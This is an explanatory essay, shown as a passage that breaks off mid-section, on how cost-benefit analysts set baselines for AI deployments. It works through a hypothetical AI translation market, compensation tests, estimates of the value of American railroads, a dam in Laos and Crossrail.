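# Cost-benefit analysis of AI deployments that change their own baselines

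## Baselines in cost-benefit analysis and how a deployment disturbs them

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for judging whether a project, regulation or technology leaves society better off. The analyst estimates its effects on everyone it touches, puts a money value on as many of those effects as possible, and subtracts the costs from the benefits. Governments use the method for railways, dams and pollution rules, and economists now apply it to artificial intelligence. It compares the world with the change to the world without it, which economists call the baseline, or the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the baseline once the change has happened, so analysts reconstruct it from things they can observe, but a large enough deployment alters those things too.

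HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, distinguishes appraisal, which estimates effects before a decision, from evaluation, which measures them afterwards. Both need a baseline. Officials must describe "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue. HM Treasury warns that this does not mean doing nothing, because people and public bodies go on pursuing their aims with the money they already have. Deadweight is the part of an outcome that would have happened anyway, and additionality is the part the proposal causes.

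A before-and-after comparison is not enough to measure a deployment's effect, because some of the change might have happened anyway. Suppose a clinic reads 10,000 scans in the year before it buys an AI reader and 13,000 in the year after. If the clinic had already hired a radiologist who would have read 2,000 of the extra 3,000 scans without the AI, the AI accounts for only 1,000. An analyst whose baseline is too pessimistic will overstate the benefit of the purchase.

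### What a deployment can and cannot change

A deployment does not change what would have happened without it. For example, no later event can change what a translated contract would have cost if AI translation had never arrived.

Deploying AI changes the evidence about what the world would be like without it. An analyst who wants to know what a translation would cost without AI may look up today's price, which AI has already pushed down. Another may compare translators who use AI with translators who don't, but if the non-users have lost clients to the users, the gap between the groups overstates how much the tool benefits anyone. Economists call an effect on people counted as untreated a spillover. A third may test how fast translators work unaided, using people who have worked with the tool for two years and may be out of practice.

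A deployment also changes the prices and quantities used to measure its gains. Better data would not solve this problem. Even someone who knew everything about the world without AI would have to decide whether to multiply the saving per translation by the number of translations people used to buy or the number they buy now.

A deployment also changes what happens if it stops. If translation agencies have let their staff go and students have chosen other degrees, switching the AI off would not bring back the world that never had it, at least not for some years. Someone deciding whether to withdraw a system therefore needs this poorer fallback as a baseline, instead of the world without the system that is the baseline for adopting it, and the two decisions can have quite different answers. In the *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that HM Treasury commissioned, Freeman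 and Groom (2026) recommend that analysts handle lock-in and irreversibility with real options methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open, rather than by adjusting the discount rate.

Analysts use a discount rate to compare sums that fall in different years. People generally prefer to have benefits sooner, so the analyst divides a net benefit arriving in year t by (1 + r)^t, where r is the rate. At the 3.5% that the UK used until this year, £1,000 in year five is worth £842 now. At the 3% that Freeman and Groom recommended, it is worth about £863. The government adopted the lower rate (University of York, 2026), and HM Treasury updated its guidance to match on 28 October.

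The discount rate includes an estimate of economic growth, partly because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them. Freeman and Groom cut that estimate from 2% to 1.5% a year. An appraisal of a bypass or a hospital wing can treat growth as given, but a deployment that raised the growth rate of the whole economy would change a number in the formula used to value it.

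### Surplus, and why small projects are easy

The economist Arnold Harberger reduced valuation to three postulates, which Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger (2011) set out in *Principles Underlying the Economic Analysis of Projects*. First, the most a buyer would pay for one more unit of a good measures the benefit of that unit. Second, the least a supplier would accept for it measures its cost. Third, the analyst adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them.

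Most buyers would have paid more than the market price if they had to, and the difference is their consumer surplus. Producer surplus is the amount by which the price exceeds the least sellers would have accepted. Jenkins and colleagues illustrate both with a new cement plant. The plant adds to supply, which lowers the price of cement. Buyers gain on every bag. Rival producers lose some of their surplus, and some of them cut back, which frees labour and materials for other uses. The plant's gross benefit is its own sales receipts, plus the buyers' gain, minus the rivals' loss. If the plant is small relative to its market, the price barely moves, and the receipts alone are a good measure of the benefit.

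A partial equilibrium analysis studies one market and holds prices and behaviour elsewhere fixed. General equilibrium analysis lets prices, wages and quantities in all the linked markets adjust together. In *Welfare change in general equilibrium*, Dinwiddy and Teal (1996) explain that when a technical improvement makes one good cheaper, demand shifts for its substitutes and complements, and wages and the return on capital in the industry may change too. They expect most projects important enough to deserve a cost-benefit analysis to have such effects. Students nevertheless learn partial equilibrium analysis, and officials apply it. In *Welfare Analysis* (2016), Farrow and Rose trace the approach from the standard textbooks into US government guidance, which bars analysts from counting "secondary" or "multiplier" effects.

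The narrower method is justified for marginal projects, which are too small to change the prices, incomes or growth that the analyst uses to value them. In *On non-marginal cost-benefit analysis*, Dietz and Hepburn (2010) restate the theorem that a marginal project raises welfare if its discounted benefits exceed its discounted costs. The proof assumes that every extra pound is worth the same to the people who get it, which is nearly true over a small change. But when a project adds several per cent to a country's consumption, the last pound is worth noticeably less than the first. Dietz and Hepburn derive a formula for the resulting error.

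HM Treasury also assumes that most proposals are too small to affect national output perceptibly, so it tells officials to leave output out of their comparisons. It makes some allowance for "transformational change", which it defines as radical, permanent and qualitative, but mainly by asking officials to explain and support their assumptions. Its own review had listed weak assessment of such change as one of six failings in the guidance, and according to *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), further instructions were still to come. Freeman and Groom go further, saying that no standard discount rate suits the largest projects and that these need their own welfare analysis.

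### A translation at half the price

The yardstick problem is easiest to see in a hypothetical market. Suppose buyers spend 100,000 a year on 1,000 translations at 100 each. AI halves the price to 50, and buyers still spend 100,000 a year but now get 2,000 translations. Without AI, the market would have stayed the same, so the baseline is clear. How much have the buyers gained?

| Way of counting | Calculation | Gain to buyers |
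|---|---|---|
| Saving on the old quantity | 1,000 × 50 | 50,000 |
| Saving on the new quantity | 2,000 × 50 | 100,000 |
| Saving on the average of the two | 1,500 × 50 | 75,000 |
| Consumer surplus from the demand curve | 100,000 × ln 2 | about 69,300 |

The last row is exact. If spending stays at 100,000, people buy a quantity of 100,000/p at any price p. As the price falls from 100 to 50, each small drop saves buyers the size of the drop times the quantity they buy at that price. Adding up these savings gives the integral of 100,000/p from 50 to 100, which is 100,000 × (ln 100 − ln 50), or 100,000 × ln 2.

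The old-quantity figure is 28% too low because it leaves out the gain from the extra 1,000 translations. The new-quantity figure is 44% too high because it is calculated as if the buyers of those translations would have paid 100. They were willing to pay less, so a buyer willing to pay 80 gained 30, and one willing to pay 51 gained 1. The averaging rule, a common shortcut, is about 8% too high because it replaces a curved demand line with a straight one.

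An analyst working after the price has fallen is likely to use the largest figure, because the 2,000 translations are what they can count. Economic historians did much the same when they computed the "social saving" of American railroads from the freight that railroads actually carried. Some analysts also do this with AI when they multiply the tasks people now do with it by the hours each would have taken without it.

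All four figures cover buyers only. Translators sold 1,000 translations at 100 and now sell few or none. If they could earn just as much in other work, they lose nothing, and 69,300 is the whole gain. But suppose a limited supply of translators kept the price at 100, and their next best work pays the equivalent of 60 per translation. They then earned a producer surplus of 40 on each translation, and as a group they lose 40,000. The net gain drops to 29,300, because more than half of what buyers gained is income that translators used to have.

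Harberger's third postulate counts a pound lost by a translator as equal to a pound gained by a client. Many economists disagree, and Freeman and Groom urge the government to routinely weight gains and losses by income. On their recommended scale, a person with half of another's income gets about 2.4 times the weight. If translators earn half what their clients earn, their loss of 40,000 counts as about 95,000, and the deployment that looked clearly worthwhile now fails the cost-benefit test.

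The price of 50 can also mislead. Jenkins and colleagues define a distortion as anything that makes what buyers pay for the last unit differ from what it costs to supply, including taxes, subsidies, monopoly markups, pollution and congestion. If a subsidy lets a firm sell a translation for 50 when the computing and electricity cost 60, the table leaves out 20,000 of the cost of the 2,000 translations.

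### Harberger's rule for other markets

Cheap translation will reduce demand for substitutes such as language lessons. Harberger's reasoning suggests that an analyst should count effects in other markets, such as those on teachers and their pupils, only where those markets are distorted. In an undistorted market, the last lesson is worth to the pupil what it costs the teacher to give, so when a few people drop their lessons, the value society loses equals the cost it saves.

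In *When Can Benefit–Cost Analyses Ignore Secondary Markets?*, Kotchen and Levinson (2022) show that analyses can ignore secondary markets completely when costs in those markets are constant. If coffee becomes more expensive, for example, some drinkers switch to tea, and the demand curve for tea shifts outward. This shift isn't a gain in surplus for tea drinkers, though it looks like one. The demand curve for coffee already reflects the option of switching to tea, so adding the apparent gain would count the same thing twice.

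The accounting is more complicated when the price in the second market moves. Suppose 1,000 hours of lessons a month sell at 40 an hour. Cheap translation cuts the number of hours pupils want at that price to 900, so the price falls to 38 and the market settles at 950 hours. With straight-line supply and demand, teachers lose 1,950 and the remaining pupils gain 1,850, a net loss of 100. Kotchen and Levinson show that without income effects (changes in demand that come from people being richer or poorer) this net effect is always a loss, whichever way the first price moved and whether the goods are substitutes or complements. An analyst who ignores such markets therefore always overstates the net benefit, though usually by little. The effect on teachers is much larger than the net loss, because most of what they lose is a transfer to pupils.

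A distortion such as a tax changes this calculation. If each hour of lessons brings in 10 of tax, the 50 lost hours cost the government 500 in revenue, five times the leftover loss. For that reason, Harberger's 1964 and 1971 papers concentrated on markets where price and cost already differ.

The usual textbook defence of ignoring secondary markets is that analysts estimate demand curves from real data in which other prices were also moving, so the curves already include the side effects. Kotchen and Levinson reviewed 56 official analyses of major US Clean Air Act rules since 1997 and found that, with rare exceptions, the analysts had neither looked at secondary markets nor estimated demand in a way that would have captured their effects. The omission mostly did no harm. In two worked cases, a tax on sugary drinks in Mexico with milk as the substitute and a tax on US heating oil with natural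 gas as the substitute, the error from ignoring the second market was smaller than the likely error in estimating how demand for the taxed good responds to its own price.

That is decent evidence for leaving out side markets when one policy slightly changes one price. It is weaker evidence when a single technology cuts the cost of translating, drafting, coding and tutoring at once, because the omitted loss depends on how closely the markets are linked and how large the side markets are relative to the first.

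### Compensation, and the trip back

The usual justification for adding one person's gain to another's loss dates from 1939, when the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is desirable if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Allan Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, describes Kaldor's example, the 1846 repeal of the English Corn Laws, which hurt landowners and helped everyone who ate bread. The test doesn't require the gainers to actually pay the compensation. With gains and losses unweighted, AI translation passes, because buyers gain 69,300 and could give translators 40,000 of it. On Kaldor's view, whether anyone pays the translators is a political question.

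To apply the test, an analyst needs to know how much each person could pay or would need to receive, and Hicks gave two ways to measure this. The compensating variation is the amount of money a person could give up after the change and still be as well off as before it. The equivalent variation is the extra money that would make a person as well off without the change as they would be with it. In the translation example, suppose the buyers together have an income of 1,000,000 and always spend a tenth of it on translation. Halving the price is then worth as much to them as multiplying their income by 2^0.1. Their compensating variation is about 67,000 and their equivalent variation about 71,800, with the consumer surplus of 69,300 in between. If their income were only 200,000, so that translation took half of it, the two figures would be about 58,600 and 82,800. The larger a good's share of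 the budget, the more the result depends on whether the analyst starts from the world before or after the change.

The equivalent variation of adopting something equals the loss, measured as a compensating variation, from taking it away again. So, measured by compensating variation, buyers gain 67,000 when AI translation arrives and lose 71,800 when it is withdrawn, although they end where they began. Feldman remarks that this "should puzzle and disturb the reader". The calculation assumes that no skills have decayed and no translators have retrained, both of which would add to the loss.

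In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that a change and its reversal can both pass the Kaldor-Hicks test. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) retells a small example by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. A man has two units of wheat and a woman has one unit of cotton. A project would leave him with one unit of wheat and her with two of cotton. Both would rather have one unit of each good than two of either. The project passes because she could then give him a unit of cotton, leaving him with one of each, which he prefers to his original two of wheat, and her with the one cotton she started with. Undoing the project also passes. Back in the original state, he could give her a unit of wheat, leaving her with one of each, which she prefers to two of cotton, and him with one wheat, the same as under the project.

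Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails it. This removes the contradiction but gives no verdict in cases like Coleman's.

Just and colleagues think this paradox should be of very little concern to people who appraise real projects. They prove that when a society's productive possibilities stay the same, a reversal requires an inferior good, meaning one that people buy less of as they get richer. When those possibilities change, a reversal requires the old and new possibilities to cross, so that the society can make more of one thing than before and less of another. Ordinary technical progress only adds to what a society can make, so the paradox cannot arise in that case.

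Their proof measures everything in units of a good, but practical analyses use money at market prices. In 1974 the economist Robin Boadway showed that, when gains are measured in money, the sum of compensating variations can be positive both for a change and for its reversal. Later work found that this normally happens when a change alters relative prices and people respond by substituting one good for another. Feldman lists the situations in which adding up money gains produces no contradiction. One is that relative prices do not change, which is the standard assumption in cost-benefit studies, but a deployment that halves a price violates it.

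The crossing condition is also more likely to be met by an AI deployment than by a new bridge. Suppose cheap machine translation lets a country produce far more routine documents but, ten years on, leaves it able to provide fewer sworn court interpretations, because fewer people have trained for the work. The country's old and new sets of possibilities would then cross. Just and colleagues answer that most policies can change in small steps, so a society can choose the best point among many sets of possibilities and need not jump between two. That answer works as long as the old possibilities stay open, and they close when the people with the skills they depend on have left the trade.

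## American railroads: three estimates of the same benefit

By 1890 railroads reached so much of the United States that nobody could observe what the country would have been like without them. Economists have been trying to work this out since the 1960s. Their estimates of the cost of not having railroads that year range from 2.7% to about 27% of national output, although they used much the same map and freight rates.

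### Fogel's social saving

The lowest figure comes from the economic historian Robert Fogel, whose 1964 book *Railroads and American Economic Growth* challenged the common view that the country could not have grown rich without railroads. Fogel calculated how much more it would have cost to move the goods of 1890 by river, canal and wagon, and called this extra cost the social saving. Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, gives the formula:

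social saving = (old cost per unit − new cost per unit) × new quantity

In the translation example this is the saving on the new quantity, the largest of the four figures.

Fogel concentrated on farm products. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013), a working paper with the same title as Fogel's book, breaks down his total of $321 million a year. Without railroads, shipping farm goods from the Midwest to the East and South would have cost $73 million more, or 0.6% of output, and moving them from farms to the first market would have cost $248 million more, or 2.1%. The $248 million includes $154 million in yearly rent on land more than 40 miles from navigable water, which Fogel assumed farmers might have had to abandon.

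The freight rates explain why distance from the farm to the depot mattered so much. Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, lists the rates he and his co-authors took from Fogel: 0.63 cents per ton-mile by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon. Hauling a ton ten miles by wagon cost as much as sending it 367 miles by rail. Water was a decent substitute for rail on long routes.

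Lance Davis, in a review essay on the book, expressed the result as a delay. Without railroads, Americans would not have reached their average income of 1 January 1890 until 31 March 1890.

### Why 2.7% was meant to be an upper bound

Fogel deliberately held the quantity of freight fixed. Without railroads, the country could still have shipped the same goods between the same places by paying the extra $321 million. People would have switched to alternatives, such as growing wheat nearer the rivers, only if these cost less than the higher freight bill. So the loss would have been at most 2.7%.

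The bound can be very loose. If buyers always spend the same total on a good, as in the translation example, and its price falls to a tenth, the social saving is nearly four times the buyers' gain. Leunig calculates that for passenger railways in England and Wales in 1865, the social saving would be at least 4.5 times the passengers' gain, because trains cut the price of travel to an eighth or less and demand responded strongly. The bound is tighter for American farm freight, because without railroads the cost of shipping between regions would only have about doubled.

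Fogel also thought that Americans would have dug more canals if they had no railroads. In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979), a reply to his critics, he estimated the loss at 1.8% of output if they had built 5,000 extra miles, and at 1.9% if those canals had cost twice what he expected. The economist Paul David calculated that Fogel's numbers implied a return of more than 50% a year on the new canals, which is high enough that somebody would probably have built them.

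The price of water transport without railroads is harder to estimate, because boats in 1890 were competing with trains. Fogel assumed that water rates would have stayed the same. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad redux* describes the economist Thomas Holmes's objection to Fogel's use of competitive theory to predict how water transport would have developed. Carriers without rivals might have charged more, which would push the loss above Fogel's ceiling. Davis mentions the opposite possibility, that canals with more traffic could have cut their costs.

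In a 1969 article subtitled "Professor Fogel on and off the Rails", David mainly objected that the freight bill leaves out losses elsewhere in the economy. He stressed increasing returns to scale, where a producer's cost per unit falls as output grows. If more expensive freight had kept factories small, their goods would have cost more to make. Rotemberg explains in *Railroads and the Rise of American Manufacturing* that Fogel's reasoning holds only if every other activity is worth, at the margin, about what it costs. David and Fogel argued over particular exceptions, but nobody measured how much these mattered nationally until decades later.

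### Why railroad counties make a poor comparison

Economists with county records can try the more direct method of comparing counties that got a railroad with counties that didn't. Donaldson and Hornbeck explain why this cannot measure the national gain. Suppose a new line adds $10 million a year to an inland county's output, but $6 million of that is trade that used to go through a river port in another county. The port county loses $6 million, so comparing the two counties gives a difference of $16 million, although the country has gained only $4 million.

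The line also helps counties that already had railroads, because they can now trade with one more place, and this biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Adding more counties to the sample solves neither problem, because trade links all of them, leaving no unaffected group to show what would have happened without railroads.

### Market access, step by step

*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2016) measures how much the whole railroad network changed each county's trading position, rather than whether the county had a railroad. This measure, called market access, applies to every county, including those without track.

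They began by building a map of navigable rivers, canals, lakes, coasts, railroads and wagon routes, and found the cheapest way to send a ton of freight between every pair of counties. They then added up the people each county could reach, counting distant people for less:

market access of county o = sum over all other counties d of population(d) × (1 + t/P)^−θ

Here t is the cost of sending a ton from o to d, P is the average value of a ton of freight, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as shipping costs rise. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg 2024) reuses the method and estimates P at $38.70 and θ at 3.05. A farm might be ten miles by wagon from a depot that is 500 miles by rail from a city of 100,000. Delivering a ton costs $6.46, including two transfers at 50 cents each, and the city adds about 62,000 to the county's market access. Without the railroad, the farmer might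 have to drive 40 miles to a river and ship 500 miles by boat. Delivering a ton would then cost $12.69, and the city would add only about 42,000.

Donaldson and Hornbeck next compared changes in farmland values between 1870 and 1890 in counties of the same state whose market access had grown by different amounts. They used land because, unlike workers and capital, it cannot move to a better location, so better market access should raise its price. The result is an elasticity, the percentage by which land values rise when market access rises by 1%. In Hornbeck and Rotemberg's version it is 0.286, so 10% more market access raises land values by about 2.8%. Investors may have laid track where they expected growth anyway, but the estimates remain similar when the economists control for a county's own railroads and rely on changes elsewhere in the network.

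Finally, they deleted every railroad from the 1890 map, found the new cheapest routes, recalculated market access, and used the elasticity to work out the new land values. American farmland would have lost 60% of its value. The land yielded about 5.35% of national output a year, so the annual loss would have been 60% of that, or 3.2% of national output.

This figure is close to Fogel's, although Donaldson and Hornbeck reached it without fixing the quantity of freight or guessing which land farmers would abandon. But an estimate based on farmland rents can never exceed 5.35%, even if railroads had been essential to every farm in the country.

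### How distortions break the upper bound

Fogel's argument relies on people choosing the cheapest way to cope without railroads. They do so only if the prices they face match the costs to society. Suppose a mill spends $4 on the inputs for a sack of flour and charges $5 for it. Freight costs 50 cents by rail and would cost 80 cents by canal. A customer who values the flour at $5.60 would buy it for $5.50 delivered by rail, but not for $5.80 delivered by canal.

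Fogel's method counts a loss of 30 cents on this sack, the extra freight. The real loss is $1.10, because the country gives up flour worth $5.60 and saves only $4.50 in inputs and rail freight. The customer loses 10 cents and the mill loses a dollar. The sack was worth making even if it went by canal, since it would have used $4.80 of resources, but the markup raised the price above what the customer would pay. If the mill had charged $4, and a customer who valued the flour at $4.60 had dropped out, the loss would have been 10 cents, less than the 30 cents Fogel's method counts.

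The markup is a distortion in Harberger's sense, so under his rule analysts should count side effects in the markets where it occurs. Rotemberg points out that distortions also reverse the effect of elastic demand. In Fogel's framework, the more easily people cut back on freight, the less they lose without railroads. With distortions, cutting back shrinks activities that were worth more than they cost, so the loss can grow. A social saving calculated from fixed quantities may therefore be too low.

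Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate these distortions from the manufacturing censuses of 1860, 1870 and 1880. In the average county, manufacturers spent 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg take the other 20 cents as a sign that firms produced too little, perhaps because they had market power or could not borrow enough.

To find out what more of each input would have been worth, they assume that each industry has a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which 1% more of an input raises output by the same percentage however much is already used, and constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles output. Under these assumptions, an input's share of an industry's total costs equals the percentage by which 1% more of it raises output. The average share for materials was 0.71 in 1860. If a county's manufacturers spent 57 cents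 of each dollar of revenue on materials, 1% more materials would have cost 0.57 cents and brought in 0.71 cents. An extra dollar of materials was therefore worth about $1.25.

Economists call the gain from moving more inputs into such uses an improvement in allocative efficiency. It requires no better machines or methods. In counties whose market access grew one standard deviation (about 24%) more than their neighbours' between 1860 and 1880, manufacturing revenue grew about 19% more, spending on each input 16% to 20% more, and the surplus of revenue over costs about 20% more. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found no clear improvement in what factories got from given inputs, and the distortions didn't shrink. The counties had more factories, of about the usual size.

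### Fixed population or fixed worker welfare

One county can gain factories because another loses them, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg needed a general equilibrium model to estimate the national effect. In the model, removing the railroads makes goods more expensive and pushes workers towards the waterways. They also have to decide whether workers can leave the country or never immigrate.

If the population stays at its 1890 level, national productivity falls by 5.5%. This leaves out the extra cost of freight, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg add Fogel's 2.7%, for a total of 8.2%, about three times his estimate. If workers' real wages stay at their 1890 level instead, the population has to be 66% smaller, between its actual sizes in 1840 and 1870, and productivity falls by 26.7%. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also calculated cases in between.

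| Fall in US population | Fall in workers' real wages | Fall in national productivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 5.5% |
| 33% | 22% | 14% |
| 51% | 13% | 20% |
| 66% | None | 26.7% |

The 33% case removes everyone born abroad and the white American-born children of foreign-born parents. Within a decade, workers inside the United States had moved about 77% as much as the model predicts, and the 51% case assumes that migrants from abroad responded just as strongly. Hornbeck and Rotemberg expect the true figure to be between the first and last rows.

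Every row uses the same map, freight rates and distortions. The 26.7% in the bottom row is 24 percentage points higher than Fogel's 2.7%, and about 21 of those points come from the choice of what to hold fixed.

That choice matters so much only because of the distortions. Donaldson and Hornbeck also held real wages fixed, and the population in their model fell by 58%, but the loss was only 3.2%. In an undistorted economy, a worker who never arrives would have produced output worth roughly his wage, so other people lose little. The direct saving on freight is then, to a first approximation, the whole gain from railroads, a result known as Hulten's theorem. In a distorted economy, a worker's output can be worth more than his wage, and other people lose the difference if he never arrives.

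Most of the 26.7% comes from multiplying three numbers. The average gap between what inputs added to revenue and what they cost was 0.132 of revenue. Without railroads, the use of inputs falls by about two-thirds, or 1.11 in logarithms. Total revenue was 1.6 times national output because firms sell materials to one another, so the same flour counts in the sales of both the miller and the baker. The product is 0.234 in logarithms, a fall of about 21%. The rest comes from production shifting away from the counties with the largest gaps.

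### Do immigrants who never came count as a loss?

The model holds real wages fixed, so it assumes that a worker who stays in Europe is as well off as he would have been in Kansas. The 26.7% therefore includes no loss to him. It measures the value his work would have added above his wage, and in the model that value goes to local owners in the United States.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg count only gains in the United States, so their highest figure is too high as an estimate of the world's gain from American railroads. A worldwide appraisal would have to subtract the surplus that immigrant workers would have created at home, where firms also had markups and credit limits. An appraisal for the Americans of 1860 would differ again, because most of these immigrants had not yet arrived.

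The fixed-population case avoids these questions, but 5.5% is a poor summary of it. Workers crowd into the places that boats can reach, and their real wages fall by almost a third. Hornbeck and Rotemberg do not weight gains and losses by who bears them, though Freeman and Groom would. With such weights, the first row of the table could look much worse.

### How firm are the distortions?

Hornbeck and Rotemberg infer distortions from the gap between revenue and recorded cost, so any cost the census missed looks like a distortion. The obvious candidates are the labour of owners who paid themselves no proper wage, and capital, whose yearly cost the economists estimated by multiplying its reported value by a mortgage rate of around 8%. Capital matters little, since assuming no distortion in its use lowers the estimated loss from 26.7% to 20.2%. More than half of the average gap comes from materials,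 which the census probably recorded better.

Farming matters more. The researchers had no comparable cost data for farms, so they assumed that farms in each county were as distorted as its factories. If they assume instead that nothing outside manufacturing was distorted, the loss falls to 16.5%.

The result depends most on the assumption of constant returns. If 10% more of every input had raised output by only 8%, spending 80 cents on inputs per dollar of revenue would have been efficient, and the same census figures would show no distortion on average. Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume constant returns because historical studies of American manufacturing generally find returns close to constant. The Cobb-Douglas form seems to matter less. It fixes the elasticity of substitution between inputs at one, which nobody can check from these data, but the estimated effect on counties is similar whether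 the researchers use 31 industries, 193, or a single production function for all manufacturing.

The 99% confidence interval for the largest estimate runs from 24.7% to 26.9%. It reflects only chance variation in the county and industry records. Changing either the population assumption or the farming assumption moves the result by far more. The model leaves out any inventions or better methods that larger markets encouraged, and including them would raise the estimate.

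Fogel's canals do much worse under this method. Replacing the railroads with his proposed network still leaves a loss of 23.5%, so the canals offset only 12% of the loss from removing the railroads. Keeping the railroads at double the freight rates would have caused a much smaller loss of 8.7%.

### What the railroads earned from it

Hornbeck and Rotemberg value the 26.7% at $3.2 billion a year. They add the $285 million that the railroads earned for their investors and $414 million in annual gains to farmland, then divide by the $8.1 billion cost of the track, equipment and land, which gives a social return of 48% a year. The railroads captured 7% of that, so their own accounts would have shown investors a private return of only 3.5%.

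The $3.2 billion estimate is probably too high. By the averages above, the whole surplus of revenue over input costs in 1890 was 0.132 × 1.6, or about 21% of national output. That is $2.5 billion, and removing the railroads could not destroy more surplus than existed. The likely cause is the problem that Dietz and Hepburn describe, in which a formula for small changes is applied to a very large one. The formula adds up percentage losses measured against a shrinking economy, but the $3.2 billion was calculated by applying them all to the economy at its full 1890 size. If about two-thirds of the surplus had disappeared along with two-thirds of the inputs, the loss would be nearer $1.7 billion and the social return about 30%. The railroads would still have collected only about an eighth of that return.

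## A dam in Laos and a railway under London

Hornbeck and Rotemberg probably overvalued American railroads because they applied a formula for small changes to a very large one. In 2010 Dietz and Hepburn worked out how large this kind of error can get, and tested the result on a hydroelectric dam in Laos and a plan to limit global warming. Crossrail, the London railway now called the Elizabeth line, raised a different problem. It was too small to change Britain's average income much, but its promoters expected it to change where people worked and how productive they were. The British government developed new appraisal methods to count such gains.

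### Treating a large gain as a small one

Conventional appraisals use discounted cash flow. The analyst discounts the project's net benefit in each year, adds up the results and approves the project if the total is positive. The discount rate r is roughly δ + ηg, where δ is the rate at which people discount future wellbeing and g is the growth rate of consumption. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income.

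The full calculation compares people's wellbeing with and without the project:

welfare change = sum over years of [u(c + Δ) − u(c)] / (1 + δ)^t

Here c is consumption without the project, Δ is what the project adds or takes away, and u is the wellbeing, or utility, that people get from consumption. Discounted cash flow is a shortcut that values every unit of Δ at u′(c), the value of the first unit. The exact relation is

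u(c + Δ) = u(c) + u′(c)Δ + Ω

and Ω is the error. It is negative because each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before. When η is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and the error is

Ω = −½(Δ/c)² + ⅓(Δ/c)³ − ¼(Δ/c)⁴ + …

If a project raises a country's consumption by 10% for one year, the shortcut gives a gain of 0.1. The true gain is ln 1.1, or 0.0953, so the shortcut is about 5% too high. The percentage error is roughly half the percentage increase in consumption, so a project that adds 1% would be overvalued by about 0.5%, and an AI boom that added 20% by about 10%.

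The shortcut also makes large costs look too small. Suppose a country would consume 100 this year and 100 next year without a dam, and its people are not impatient. It spends 10 this year on the dam. The dam passes a discounted cash flow test if it returns more than 10 next year. With logarithmic utility, people are better off only if it returns more than 11.1, and if η is 3, it has to return more than 14.3.

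Calculating the dam's net benefit twice catches this mistake. Valuing the dam at consumption without the project overstates gains and understates losses, and valuing it at consumption with the project does the opposite. The true welfare change always lies between the two totals, so if both have the same sign, that sign is right. For a dam that costs 10 and returns 10.5, the first total is a gain of 0.5% of a year's consumption, the second is a loss of 1.6%, and the true change is a loss of about 0.6%.

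### Nam Theun II and the climate

Construction of Nam Theun II, a hydroelectric dam in Laos, began in 2005. According to the World Bank's appraisal, the dam would cost the country about $240 million net in the worst year of construction and bring in up to $250 million a year once it was running. Laos was consuming about $2.5 billion a year, so each figure was around a tenth of national consumption. For their baseline, Dietz and Hepburn extended the average growth of the country's output and population between 1984 and 2008.

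With η at 1.5 or below, discounted cash flow correctly approved the dam but valued it well below its true worth. With η between 3 and 3.75, the method could approve a dam that would lower welfare if it valued the project at consumption without the dam, or reject one that would raise welfare if it used consumption with the dam.

The shortcut undervalued the dam at low values of η, even though it overvalues a one-off gain, because Dietz and Hepburn express a project's true worth as the lump sum today that would be as good as the whole project. The more money people receive at once, the less each extra pound is worth to them, so matching a very valuable project takes a disproportionately large sum. With logarithmic utility, matching a gain worth 50% of a year's consumption at today's value of a pound would take a lump sum of 65%.

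Which result applies depends on η, and economists disagree about its value. Dietz and Hepburn cite estimates from 0.125 to 10, most commonly between 1 and 4. HM Treasury uses 1.3 when it weights benefits by income. At that value the usual method gets the dam's size wrong but the decision right. The World Bank's calculation also left out environmental damage, the cost of uprooting communities and any effect on the country's long-run growth, any of which might matter more than the curvature of utility.

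The climate example is a policy to hold atmospheric carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million until 2205. Dietz and Hepburn valued it with DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. With η at 0.5 and future wellbeing discounted by 1% a year, discounted cash flow undervalued the policy by $25 trillion, about 30% of its true worth. The policy was therefore worth more than the world's entire output in 2005, which is why the lump-sum effect is so strong.

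With η at 1, the error reversed the decision. The policy was worth having, but discounted cash flow rejected it on two of the three growth paths that Dietz and Hepburn tried. On one of those two, the world adopts the policy, and on the other, which they call "utopian", emissions continue but do no damage. Many earlier studies had taken their discount rate from this impossible baseline. Doing so assumes that people in the future will be rich whatever happens to the climate, and so heavily discounts the benefit of preventing damage that would make them poorer. Of 103 published estimates of the value of cutting emissions, 62 set the growth rate without accounting for the policy's effect on it.

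### What Crossrail added to time savings

Crossrail was far too small for this to matter. *Evidencing the value of the Elizabeth line*, a December 2024 report by Transport for London, puts its construction cost at £13.2 billion in 2010 prices. Spread over a decade, that was about a thousandth of what Britain consumes each year, so the curvature error would be around a twentieth of 1%. The question that mattered was Harberger's, whether the railway would change activity in distorted markets.

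A conventional transport appraisal mainly counts the time that travellers save. It credits existing passengers with the whole saving and new passengers with half of it on average, because some new passengers nearly made the trip before and others barely think it worthwhile now. Transport economists call this the rule of a half, and it gives the same answer as the averaging shortcut in the translation example. Crossrail (2005), the company promoting the line, followed this method and then added wider economic benefits, arguing that passengers' willingness to pay would not reflect some people's gains.

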